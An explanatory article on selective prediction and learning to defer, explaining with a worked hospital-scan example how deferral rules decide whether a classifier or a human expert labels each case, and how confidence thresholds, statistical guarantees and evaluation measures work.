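# Learning to defer and selective prediction: algorithms that route cases between models and humans

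## What problem do these algorithms solve?

Selective prediction and learning to defer are two families of machine-learning methods that divide decisions between a model and a person. In both, cases such as chest X-rays, credit applications or social media posts arrive in a stream, and each needs a label. An algorithm decides whether to use the model's label or ask a human for one. Selective prediction considers only the model. It withholds the labels that are likely to be wrong and does not specify who handles those cases. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the human is to be right, and hands over the cases that the human is more likely than the model to get right.

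*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes two uses that motivated the work. On online platforms, a filter catches posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and moderators screen the rest. In radiology, neural networks had outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, but many obstacles to full automation remained, and a model that triages scans is an intermediate step.

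Content moderation shows why a platform would want both models and human moderators. It is the recurring example in *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines. Platforms receive so many messages that they have to automate most of the work. But the guidelines are vague and change often, a message may refer to an event off the platform, and irony or metaphor can obscure what the writer meant.

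### The parts of the system

The **classifier**, written h(x), is the model that assigns a label to a case. Here x is all the information the model receives about the case, such as the pixels of a scan or the text of a post. The **deferral rule**, written r(x), takes the same x and returns 0 to keep the classifier's label or 1 to send the case to the human. Many papers call the deferral rule the rejector.

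The **expert** is the human who answers a deferred case, and the expert's answer, m, may be wrong. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, point out that an engineer can train the classifier and the deferral rule but must take the expert as given. The expert is a black box and may be inconsistent, and usually only a small sample of the expert's past answers is available. But the expert may have side information, meaning facts that the model cannot see. For example, a doctor may know the result of a further test that was not in the model's input.

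The deferral rule has to route each case before anyone knows the correct label, y, or the expert's answer, m. It therefore uses estimates learned from past cases that record x, y and m. This is harder when the expert has side information. Mozannar and Sontag describe the difficulty as recognising when that information would help without having access to it.

A single formula ties the parts together. If every mistake costs the same, the error rate of the whole system is

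L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where E means the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it does not. The first term counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's mistakes on the cases that get deferred. Each case contributes to only one of them. A classifier that does badly on cases it never answers therefore does the system no harm, and that fact will matter when it comes to training. **System accuracy**, the share of all cases answered correctly by whoever answered them, is 1 − L.

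Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general version, where different mistakes carry different penalties and asking the expert adds a penalty whether or not the expert is right. If a fixed penalty c replaces the whole expert term, the formula reduces to the older problem of rejection, where declining to answer carries the same penalty on every case, regardless of how accurate the human is.

Papers can differ in what 0 and 1 mean, so readers may need to check each definition. In Ruggieri and Pugnana's definition of a selective predictor, for instance, 1 means that the model answers.

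### A thousand scans

We will use one invented example throughout. A hospital has 1,000 scans to read, and each needs one of two labels. The scans fall into three kinds, and the model and the human have different strengths on each kind.

| Kind of scan | Number of scans | Model correct | Human correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 686 (98%) | 665 (95%) |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 140 (70%) | 136 (68%) |
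| Unusual | 100 | 80 (80%) | 92 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 906 (90.6%) | 893 (89.3%) |

The model alone gets 906 scans right, and the human alone gets 893. These totals are the baselines for the routing rules that later sections apply to the same scans. A system that gets more than 906 right has achieved **complementarity**, meaning it does better than either the model or the human alone.

The human gets 12 more of the unusual scans right than the model does, which is the reason to keep a human involved. The model is ahead on the first two kinds, which make up 900 of the 1,000 scans, and by 13 scans overall. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would therefore automate everything.

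Any gain from deferral has to come from which cases the deferral rule sends to the human. Suppose the hospital instead picks 100 scans at random and defers those. The model's **coverage**, the share of cases it answers itself, is then 90%. On average, the system gets 0.9 × 906 + 0.1 × 893 = 904.7 scans right, slightly fewer than the model would get alone. Random deferral produces a weighted average of the two baselines, so on average it cannot beat the better one.

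To choose well, the rule needs some signal of how likely each answer is to be right. Most classifiers attach a probability to their labels. These probabilities are **calibrated** if they match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A model that reported 98% confidence on routine scans, 70% on ambiguous ones and 80% on unusual ones would be calibrated on this table. If it reported 95% on the unusual scans, it would be overconfident there, and a rule based on its confidence would keep cases it should defer. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that classifiers' scores are not necessarily calibrated.

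Confidence scores also have to separate likely mistakes from the rest, which calibration alone does not guarantee. A model that reported 90.6% confidence on every scan would be perfectly calibrated over the thousand scans if 906 of its answers were right, but its scores would give no reason to defer one scan rather than another. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a good confidence function as one that ranks cases by the loss the model would incur on them.

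The table simplifies in several ways. It sorts the scans into kinds in advance, whereas a real deferral rule has to detect from the pixels that a scan is unusual. It also assumes that the human stays 92% accurate on unusual scans regardless of how many arrive and what other scans are in the pile, which needs testing. Finally, it does not show whether the model and the human fail on the same scans. On the 200 ambiguous scans, the model makes 60 mistakes and the human makes 64. If the human also fails on every scan the model gets wrong, no rule can get more than 140 right. If their mistakes never overlap, a rule that always picked whichever of the two was right would get all 200. The average accuracies that most organisations have to hand are not enough to work out where a system lies between those limits.

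### Routing and advice

Much of the public discussion of people working with models concerns a different arrangement, the decision aid, in which a human decides every case after seeing the model's output. Mozannar and Sontag cite algorithmic risk assessments for judges and risk scores in intensive care as examples. They contrast these tools with models that make the final prediction on a selected subset of cases.

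Punzi and colleagues draw the same contrast in their classification. Under "human oversight", the machine makes a prediction and the human accepts or overrides it. Under "learning to abstain", an orchestrator assigns each case to either the machine or the human, and whichever gets the case answers it independently. (Their survey has a further category, in which human and machine take turns correcting each other's reasoning before answering.) On a social network with human oversight, a moderator sees each message together with the model's verdict and agrees or disagrees. If the network uses learning to abstain instead, moderators read only the messages that the rule defers to them.

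A decision aid works only if the human can tell when to believe it, and there is evidence that people find this hard. Ruggieri and Pugnana summarise a controlled experiment, published by Green and Chen in 2019, in which people made predictions with the help of a risk-assessment model. The results suggested that participants could not accurately judge the quality of their own predictions or the model's, and that they did not adjust their trust in the model to its performance. Routing uses r(x), instead of the person's judgement, to decide when to rely on the model. The experiment does not show that r(x) does this better, because it tested advice rather than routing, and a deferral rule can also misestimate people's accuracy.

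Routing also removes a safeguard that a decision aid provides, at least in principle. When the model is confidently wrong about a case it keeps, no human is there to catch the mistake. In return, routing saves time. With a decision aid the radiologist reads all 1,000 scans, while at 90% coverage she reads 100. Results from one arrangement do not carry over easily to the other. The "human correct" column above describes a person working unaided, and someone who has just seen the model's label may do better or worse. The table therefore cannot be used to predict how a decision aid would perform on the same scans, and a trial of a decision aid would provide little evidence about how to route them.

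Some decisions leave no time to hand over to a human. Ruggieri and Pugnana list medical emergencies, collision detection in cars and aircraft autopilots among the settings where abstaining or deferring would do harm. In these settings, they recommend uncertainty estimates, which can inform the person in charge or trigger a fixed rule.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of letting a machine decline to classify a case is older than most of machine learning. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. His system could identify a character or reject it as too ambiguous, and it took into account the consequences of each choice. For example, reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. In a 1970 sequel, Chow worked out how many errors a system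 avoids for a given number of rejections if it rejects every case whose most probable label has a probability below a threshold. Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers. The 1970 paper mentions "rescan or manual inspection" of rejected characters, so a person could already be involved, but the mathematics assigned a fixed penalty to each rejection and did not model that person's accuracy.

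Work on selective classification, starting with a 2010 theoretical analysis by El-Yaniv and Wiener, studied how a model's selective risk (its error rate on the cases it answers) changes with coverage. This let a designer set how many cases the model must answer, or how many errors are tolerable, without assigning a penalty to rejections. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri learned one function to classify and another to reject, so rejection no longer had to be a threshold on the classifier's confidence. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the practice of training a predictor and a deferral function together to their work.

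*Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, introduced learning to defer, which takes the human's own decisions into account. The paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2018, compared this method with rejection learning on three types of simulated decision-maker. At each rate of deferral, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning, and its best versions outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel concluded that their model had adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. Mozannar and Sontag dispute this, arguing that the method does not let the model adapt to the expert and that its training objective does not reliably lead to the best decisions. In 2020 they proposed a consistent surrogate loss, a smooth training objective whose minimum, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, yields the best possible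 classifier and deferral rule.

Most later work keeps this set-up and relaxes one part of it at a time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists extensions including systems with several experts, deferral rules fitted after the classifier, experts who were absent from the training data, and tasks where the answer is a number instead of a label.

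## When should a model decline to answer?

A model should decline when answering would, on average, cost more than declining. Chow's threshold follows from that comparison. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and declining costs c. Let pₖ(x) be the probability that label k is the right one for case x. A model that answers k is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ(x), so that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable label, with an expected cost of 1 − max pₖ(x). Declining is cheaper still if c < 1 − max pₖ(x), which rearranges to

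max pₖ(x) < 1 − c.

Under **Chow's rule**, a model declines when the highest class probability is below 1 − c. The loss on one case does not depend on the others, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each case also minimizes the total expected loss.

In the earlier example of a thousand scans, the calibrated model reports 98% confidence on routine scans, 80% on unusual ones and 70% on ambiguous ones. If each error carries a penalty of 1 and each declined scan a penalty of 0.25, the confidence threshold is 0.75 and the model declines the 200 ambiguous scans. Answering every scan would produce 94 errors, for a total penalty of 94. Declining the ambiguous scans removes 60 errors and adds 200 × 0.25 = 50, which lowers the total to 84. Declining the 100 unusual scans as well would remove another 20 errors but add 25, raising the total to 89.

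With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model never declines if the penalty for declining is 0.5 or more. The rule requires the true probabilities, but in practice people use the model's estimates, so an overconfident model answers cases it should decline.

### Fixing an error rate or a coverage instead

It is often hard to say what c should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver: what would each disengagement cost, as a fraction of a crash? Selective classification replaces c with a tolerable error rate, and looks for the rule that answers the most cases, or with a fixed coverage, and looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors. In symbols, selective risk is

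R(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} ] / E[ 1{r(x) = 0} ],

where the numerator is the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly and the denominator is the coverage.

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the **risk-coverage curve**. In the hospital, the curve has only three points because the model assigns the same confidence to all scans of one kind.

| Cost of declining, c | Scans the model answers | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
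|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.30 | All | 100% | 94 of 1,000 | 9.4% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Routine and unusual | 80% | 34 of 800 | 4.25% |
| 0.02 to 0.20 | Routine only | 70% | 14 of 700 | 2% |

A manager ends up in the middle row by asking for at most 5% errors, asking for at least 75% coverage, or setting a penalty of 0.25 for each declined scan. The three formulations lead to much the same rules in general, according to a 2023 analysis by Franc and colleagues that Ruggieri and Pugnana summarise.

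In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show how good the curve could be by comparing real classifiers with an imaginary one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The hospital's model is right 90.6% of the time, so with perfect ranking it would make no errors until coverage passed 90.6%. At 80% coverage, its actual accuracy is 4.25 percentage points below what perfect ranking would achieve.

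Rabanser and Papernot bound this gap by a sum of five terms. The first is error that no method can remove, because some cases are inherently unpredictable from the input. The second is error from a model too simple for the task, and the third is error from confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order. The fourth comes from measuring on a finite sample, and the fifth covers imperfect training and changes in the data after training. Because the terms interact (a bigger network often improves both accuracy and ranking), the sum is more useful for deciding what to try next than for calculating exactly how much each source contributes.

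### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A threshold that gives 4% errors on one sample of scans may give 6% on the next. Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure that accounts for this variation and works with any trained classifier and any confidence score.

1. Freeze the classifier. Collect m labelled cases that played no part in training it, and sort them by confidence.
2. Choose a target error rate, and a small probability δ of the guarantee failing.
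3. Try a threshold in the middle of the sorted list. Count the n cases at or above it and the k errors among them.
4. Find the error rate b at which a sample of n cases would contain k errors or fewer with a probability of only δ′. This is the solution of Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, and it serves as an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

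The search takes about log₂ m tries, and on each one an unusually favorable sample could make the computed bound too low. The procedure therefore divides δ equally among the tries, giving each δ′ = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out sample, the true selective risk lies below the computed bound.

Suppose the hospital holds out 1,000 labelled scans in the same proportions as the table and sets δ at 5%. There are ten tries, so δ′ is 0.5%. At 80% coverage, the sample contains 34 errors in 800 answers, and the bound is about 6.4%. At 70% coverage, with 14 errors in 700 answers, it is about 3.8%. The hospital can therefore certify a 5% error target only at 70% coverage, even though the observed error rate at 80% was 4.25%. This means the model answers 100 fewer scans. With 10,000 held-out scans in the same proportions, the bound at 80% coverage falls to about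 4.9%, so the hospital can certify the target at that coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image benchmarks with δ at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with about 93.5% accuracy could answer 79% of test images under a 1% error target, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. Coverage was far lower on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the better of their two networks could answer only 26% of images under a 2% target. The networks are a decade old, but the bounds held on the test images in every reported run.

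They had thousands of held-out images, which many organisations do not. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10 with 250, 500 and 1,000 held-out images. With 1,000 images and a 5% error target, a threshold on one standard confidence score let the model answer 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The error rate was far below the target because the bound is cautious and had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once. With 250 images, the method could not certify the 5% target at any coverage for two of the five scores compared. The experiment covers one network, trained once, but a small held-out set would limit what can be certified for any model.

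### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction also uses held-out cases to set a cut-off, but it produces a set of labels that probably contains the correct one. Each of n held-out scans gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The cut-off is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where α is the tolerable chance that the set omits the correct label. For a new scan, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new scan resembles the old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 positions in the ordering, so the set omits that label with probability at most α. The model answers if the set contains exactly one label and declines otherwise.

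With α at 5%, the hospital's cut-off is the 951st of the 1,000 scores. The 906 scans that the model got right all score 0.30 or less, and the next 60, its mistakes on ambiguous scans, score 0.70. The cut-off is therefore 0.70, and any label with a probability of at least 30% enters the set. The model declines on ambiguous scans, where both labels qualify at 70% and 30%, and answers on the rest, where only one label qualifies, so coverage is 80%.

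The binomial procedure, given the same 5% limit, stopped at 70% coverage because the two guarantees cover different things. The conformal guarantee limits misses as a share of all scans, including those the model declined, and here 34 misses in 1,000 scans is 3.4%. It holds on average over possible held-out samples. The binomial guarantee limits errors among the answers the model gives, and it holds for 95% of held-out samples. The conformal guarantee is weaker for someone who receives an answer, because a 5% limit across all scans allows an error rate of up to 6.25% among the 80% that the model answers.

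With conformal prediction, the model can give the human a shortlist, such as three diagnoses out of fifty possible ones. The same ranking argument can also guarantee properties other than correctness. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used it to set a threshold above which a label would rarely change if someone rotated the image slightly, compressed it or added a little noise. Calibration needed no labelled images, and the guarantee held in all 84 of their runs. But a stable label can still be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, their convolutional networks kept the same label under more than 90% of such changes but were right only 62% to 65% of the time.

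### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. The binomial bound requires independent draws from a single population. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a new kind of spam breaks both assumptions.

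Suppose the hospital opens a specialist clinic, and of every 1,000 scans, 500 are now routine, 300 unusual and 200 ambiguous. The model is as accurate on each kind as before and still declines the 200 ambiguous scans, so coverage stays at 80% and a dashboard that tracks coverage shows no change. But the 800 answers now include 10 errors on routine scans and 60 on unusual ones, which raises selective risk from 4.25% to 8.75%. The hospital would detect the increase only by labelling a fresh sample.

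That example is mild because confidence still means what it used to on each kind of scan. Real changes in the data can also damage the ranking of cases by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on digitally corrupted photographs and on cancer-detection images from a hospital that had not supplied training data. The classifiers fell further below perfect ranking as the corruption grew stronger, and they also ranked worse on the new hospital's images, so declining the low-confidence cases no longer left just the easy ones.

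One response is to add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this novelty rejection, as opposed to the ambiguity rejection described so far. They cite a healthcare system that declines to predict for patients younger than those in its training data. Such a test can catch some changes in the population, but it does not restore the guarantee, which applied only to the original population.

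### Where confidence scores come from

The confidence score usually comes from the network's last layer. A classifier produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these into positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest is the **softmax confidence**. It requires no extra computation, and Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that for their purposes it does not have to be a true probability, as long as it ranks cases well. Chow's rule requires more, because its threshold of 1 − c is meaningful only if a model with 75% confidence is right 75% of the time. Selective classification finds its threshold on held-out data, so the threshold can be any number.

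Better calibration therefore need not improve selective prediction. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant. With two labels, this cannot change how cases rank by confidence. With more labels, it can change the ranking slightly. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, temperature scaling made confidence much better calibrated but barely changed the gap to perfect ranking.

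In the same experiment, averaging an ensemble of five independently trained networks reduced the gap more than any other method, but it required five rounds of training and five predictions per case. Kalita and Singh tried training five final layers on top of one shared network instead, and gained almost nothing over a single final layer, perhaps because five copies that share nearly all their parts make the same mistakes. Another way to approximate an ensemble without training several networks is to run one network several times with some units randomly switched off, and measure how much the output varies. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that this matched softmax confidence on CIFAR but not on ImageNet, where its error rate at 60% coverage was more than 20%, compared with 10% for softmax confidence.

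A network can also learn when to decline. Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet (2019) adds a selection head, a second output that determines whether the network answers. The selection head and classifier are trained together to minimize error on the accepted cases, with the coverage, or share of cases accepted, fixed in advance. In principle, this allows training to fit the classifier mainly to the cases it will answer.

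Other scores use the network's internals to measure how far a case lies from familiar examples, but mostly they do not help. Gogulapati measured each image's distance from the typical example of its predicted class. This distance predicted errors less well than softmax confidence did, and so did a formula that combined distance with two confidence scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing scores, including softmax confidence, on ImageNet classifiers, and most of the others did worse than softmax confidence. Their own method, which adds a carefully chosen distance to softmax confidence, came out ahead, usually by a small margin.

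### How well do classifiers rank their own errors?

A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The hospital's model scores 0.82.

Recent measurements of softmax confidence are somewhat higher on clean test images. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network scored 0.92, which was also the average for the 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks that Kalita and Singh tested. Shin and Kim report 0.865 and 0.878 for two versions of an ImageNet vision transformer. On altered or unusually difficult images, the averages for three ImageNet networks were between 0.83 and 0.85. All of these are standard research networks, not the largest systems of 2026, and the tasks mostly use everyday photographs. The worst result came from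 the one medical task, the retinal scans, on which Kalita and Singh's convolutional networks scored 0.78.

Some confident answers are still wrong even when the AUROC is 0.9. Kalita and Singh found about 15 errors among 600 answers given with at least 90% confidence. The best score they report for picking out those errors had an AUROC of only 0.77.

AUROC doesn't reflect how many errors a model makes, so researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. At very low coverage the model has answered only a handful of cases, so one error raises the selective risk sharply. With 1,000 cases, a mistake on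 the most confident answer adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as a mistake halfway down the ranking. One classifier can therefore have better accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, as Traub and colleagues found with two methods on CIFAR-10. The confident mistakes responsible were on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

Their replacement, the AUGRC, averages a different quantity: wrong answers as a share of all cases, declined ones included. A mistake at the top of the ranking then counts about twice as much as one in the middle. For right-or-wrong errors the measure has a simple form, with a standing for overall accuracy:

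AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

For the hospital's model, the rate of undetected errors averaged over every possible coverage is about 2.0%. Random ranking would give 4.7% and perfect ranking 0.4%.

The choice of measure can change how methods rank. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. But *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared two selective predictors built on vision-language models and reached the same conclusions with either measure.

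A hospital that has already chosen its threshold needs the selective risk at that threshold rather than either average, and Traub and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. Even then, a plain error count can mislead when one label is rare, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes. If 2% of scans show a disease, a model that calls every scan healthy has a 2% error rate at full coverage but misses every patient who has the disease. A single overall figure can also hide higher error rates for some groups of patients.

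### What happens to the declined cases

These measures all leave out what happens after the model declines. In the hospital, a human reads the scan. At c = 0.25, the model keeps the routine and unusual scans and gets 686 + 80 = 766 right. The 200 ambiguous scans go to the human, who gets 136 right. The total is 902, four fewer than if the model had answered everything.

By the standards of selective classification, the rule worked. It reduced selective risk from 9.4% to 4.25% and total loss from 94 to 84. But that total counts each declined scan as a loss of 0.25, which assumes the human is wrong a quarter of the time on every type of scan. The human is wrong on 32% of the ambiguous scans, which are also hard for the model, and on 8% of the unusual ones.

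A lower value of c happens to do better here. If the hospital sets c at 0.107, the human's average error rate, the threshold rises to 0.893 and the model declines the unusual scans too. The human gets 92 of those right, so the system reads 686 + 136 + 92 = 914 scans correctly, more than either the model or the human alone. But the human now has to read 300 scans, including 200 ambiguous ones that the model reads more accurately. No threshold can send the unusual scans to the human without also sending the ambiguous ones, because the model is less confident on the ambiguous scans.

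## When is a human the better choice for a case?

A human is the better choice when her chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the model's. A threshold on the model's confidence cannot make that comparison, which is why it sent the ambiguous scans to the human along with the unusual ones. The rule that does make it follows from the system's error rate, L(h, r), which adds the classifier's errors where it answers to the expert's errors where it defers. The best rule can take each case separately, as Chow's rule does. If the model keeps case x and gives its most probable label, it is wrong with probability 1 − max pₖ(x). If the expert answers, the probability of an error is 1 − a(x), where a(x) is the expert's chance of being right on a case with input x. Deferring is at least as good when

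a(x) ≥ max pₖ(x).

A human is the better choice for a case when the human is more likely than the model to be correct on it. Mozannar and Sontag proved that no combination of classifier and deferral rule has a lower error rate than this rule paired with a classifier that picks the most probable label. The rule compares the model's confidence with the human's probability of being correct, which varies from case to case, whereas Chow's rule compares it with a constant.

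In the hospital, the human is more accurate than the model only on the 100 unusual scans (92% against 80%), so only those go to her.

| Rule | Scans the human reads | Scans the system gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 0 | 906 |
| Confidence threshold of 0.75 | 200 ambiguous | 902 |
| Confidence threshold of 0.893 | 200 ambiguous, 100 unusual | 914 |
| Compare the two chances | 100 unusual | 918 |
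| Human answers everything | 1,000 | 893 |

The ambiguous scans stay with the model even though its predictions on them are uncertain. *Predict Responsibly* has a similar example, in which a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse. The model should then make the prediction despite its low confidence.

The comparison so far ignores the cost of the human's time. If each consultation costs c, measured as a fraction of an error, the system should defer when a(x) − c ≥ max pₖ(x). The human is 12 percentage points more accurate than the model on unusual scans, so deferring them is worthwhile if a reading costs less than 0.12. At a cost of 0.05 per reading, the 82 remaining errors plus 100 readings give a total cost equivalent to 87 errors, compared with 94 for the model alone. At 0.15 per reading, the total rises to 97, so the hospital should automate everything.

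### Where the human's advantage comes from

If the human sees only x, the same input as the model, and picks label k with probability qₖ(x), her chance of being right is Σ qₖ(x)pₖ(x), where pₖ(x) is the true probability of class k. This is a weighted average of the class probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model that knew these probabilities would do at least as well as she does on every case by picking the most likely class.

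Her lead on the unusual scans must therefore mean either that she has side information or that the model had too little data, or is too simple, to learn everything it could from the pixels. More data and larger models can remove the second cause but not the first.

Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which the expert has information the classifier lacks and can also apply a more complex rule. The cases fall into two groups. The expert labels the larger group perfectly, using side information for some cases and a complicated curved boundary for the rest. The classifier can only separate the labels with a straight line, which works only for the smaller group. A line fitted to all the cases will probably fail to separate the labels in either group. Fitting the line to the smaller group alone and deferring the larger group to the expert gives the lowest error rate any system could reach.

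### How high can system accuracy go?

Routing achieves its highest possible accuracy when each kind of case that x can identify goes to whichever party is more accurate on it. That accuracy is E[max(a(x), max pₖ(x))], or 918 out of 1,000 in the hospital. It can't be calculated from average accuracies alone. The table adds a second hospital with the same model and a human of the same overall accuracy.

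| Kind of scan | Model correct | Human correct, first hospital | Human correct, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 routine | 686 | 665 | 679 |
| 200 ambiguous | 140 | 136 | 136 |
| 100 unusual | 80 | 92 | 78 |
| All 1,000 | 906 | 893 | 893 |
| Ceiling with routing | | 918 | 906 |

In the second hospital, the human is slightly worse than the model on every kind of scan, so routing gains nothing. Both hospitals have the same totals, 906 and 893, so you can't tell from the totals alone whether routing would help.

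The ceiling also depends on how finely x sorts the cases. Suppose half of the ambiguous scans in the first hospital show signs of earlier surgery. The human gets 80 of those 100 scans right and the model 65, while on the other 100 she gets 56 and the model 75. The totals for ambiguous scans are still 136 and 140, but if the rule can detect the surgery, the ceiling rises to 933. Sorting the cases more finely can never lower the ceiling, but it leaves fewer past cases of each kind for estimating the human's accuracy.

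Following whichever party is more confident can be less accurate than using either one alone, even if both are calibrated. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answer to each of 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. A human has 90% confidence on half of the cases and 70% on the rest, and gets 450 and 350 right, also 800 in total. The more confident party is the human on the first half and the model on the second. If 500 of the model's correct answers are in the first half and only 300 are in the second, following the more confident party gets 450 + 300 = 750 right.

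Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a general result of this kind for tasks with two labels. Any fixed strategy that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into a label will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The optimal deferral rule avoids this problem because it uses both parties' accuracy on the same kind of case, not just each party's average accuracy at a given level of confidence. In the example, a rule based on these accuracies would do the reverse, taking the model's answers on the first half and the human's on the second, and would get 850 right.

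Similar limits apply when a person combines a model's output with her own judgement. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved conditions under which the combined system cannot achieve complementarity and constructed examples where it can. They note that even carefully designed systems have often failed to achieve it in experiments.

### Spending the time that automation saves

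If the human reads only 100 scans, she has time left over that could go into reading them more carefully. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, include this in the objective. Let S be the cases that the model answers and T the rest. The system chooses S, T and the effort kₓ spent on each case in T so as to minimize

Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over T, with Σ kₓ ≤ B.

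Here g(x) is the model's expected error, f(x, k) is the human error after k units of effort, and B is the total effort available. A unit can be a minute of a doctor's time or one more doctor's opinion.

Extra human effort can make humans the better choice for a case. Suppose three doctors read each scan sent to them, each as accurate as the human in the first hospital, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 98.2% of unusual scans and 75.8% of ambiguous ones. The ambiguous scans, which should not go to a single doctor, should therefore go to the three doctors too. The system then gets about 936 scans right with 900 readings, fewer than the 1,000 needed without a model. Assuming independence overstates the doctors' accuracy if the same features of an ambiguous scan mislead all three, which may happen.

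Raghu and colleagues tested their approach on photographs of the retina, used to decide whether a diabetic patient's eye disease needs a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and doctors had then settled the reference answer through discussion. The researchers sampled from the recorded grades rather than having doctors work with the system. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, the model's was 4%, and that of what the paper calls optimal triage was about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving more grades to each of the photographs left to doctors. The doctors were more likely than the model to be right on only about 5% of the photographs.

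To rank the photographs, the researchers trained one small network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the model's. Ranking by the difference between the two predictions beat both full automation and spreading the doctors' effort equally. Ranking by the model's uncertainty alone also beat both, but by a smaller margin. Ranking by the true error rates, which no clinic would know in advance, did much better than either of these rankings, so poor estimates of who would be wrong were limiting the system's performance on this task.

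Their framework can also multiply the model's errors by a factor λ, for organisations that consider a machine's mistake worse than a person's. In the first hospital, with one doctor per scan, the doctor becomes the better choice for ambiguous scans once λ exceeds 0.32/0.30, or about 1.07, and for routine scans once it exceeds 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. On the retinal photographs, the researchers could identify 44% of the images on which the model made no errors, and even a large λ gives no reason to pay for a human for those images.

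### Is the most accurate model the best partner?

Once the human reads the unusual scans, the hospital no longer benefits from the model's 80 correct answers on them. A different model might get 686 routine, 152 ambiguous and 50 unusual scans right. Alone, it would be right on 888 scans, 18 fewer than the original model. With the human reading the unusual scans, the total would be 686 + 152 + 92 = 930, which is 12 more than the original model and the human get together.

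Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models to be partners in this sense. Their objective rewards the accuracy of the team's final answers and subtracts a penalty for each consultation. In one test, they used 127 images of lymph node tissue that pathologists had diagnosed under time pressure. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. A model trained without regard to the human was wrong on 29% of that group, while the model trained for the team made no errors there. The team model made more errors than the other model on images that the pathologists almost always diagnosed correctly.

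That is the intended pattern, but a tenth of 127 images is about 13, so the improvement is roughly four images. Training for the team reduced the loss across the whole set by 2%.

The same argument applies to decisions that have rewards instead of correct labels. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) proposes jointly training a policy that chooses actions and a model that routes each decision to a human or to that policy.

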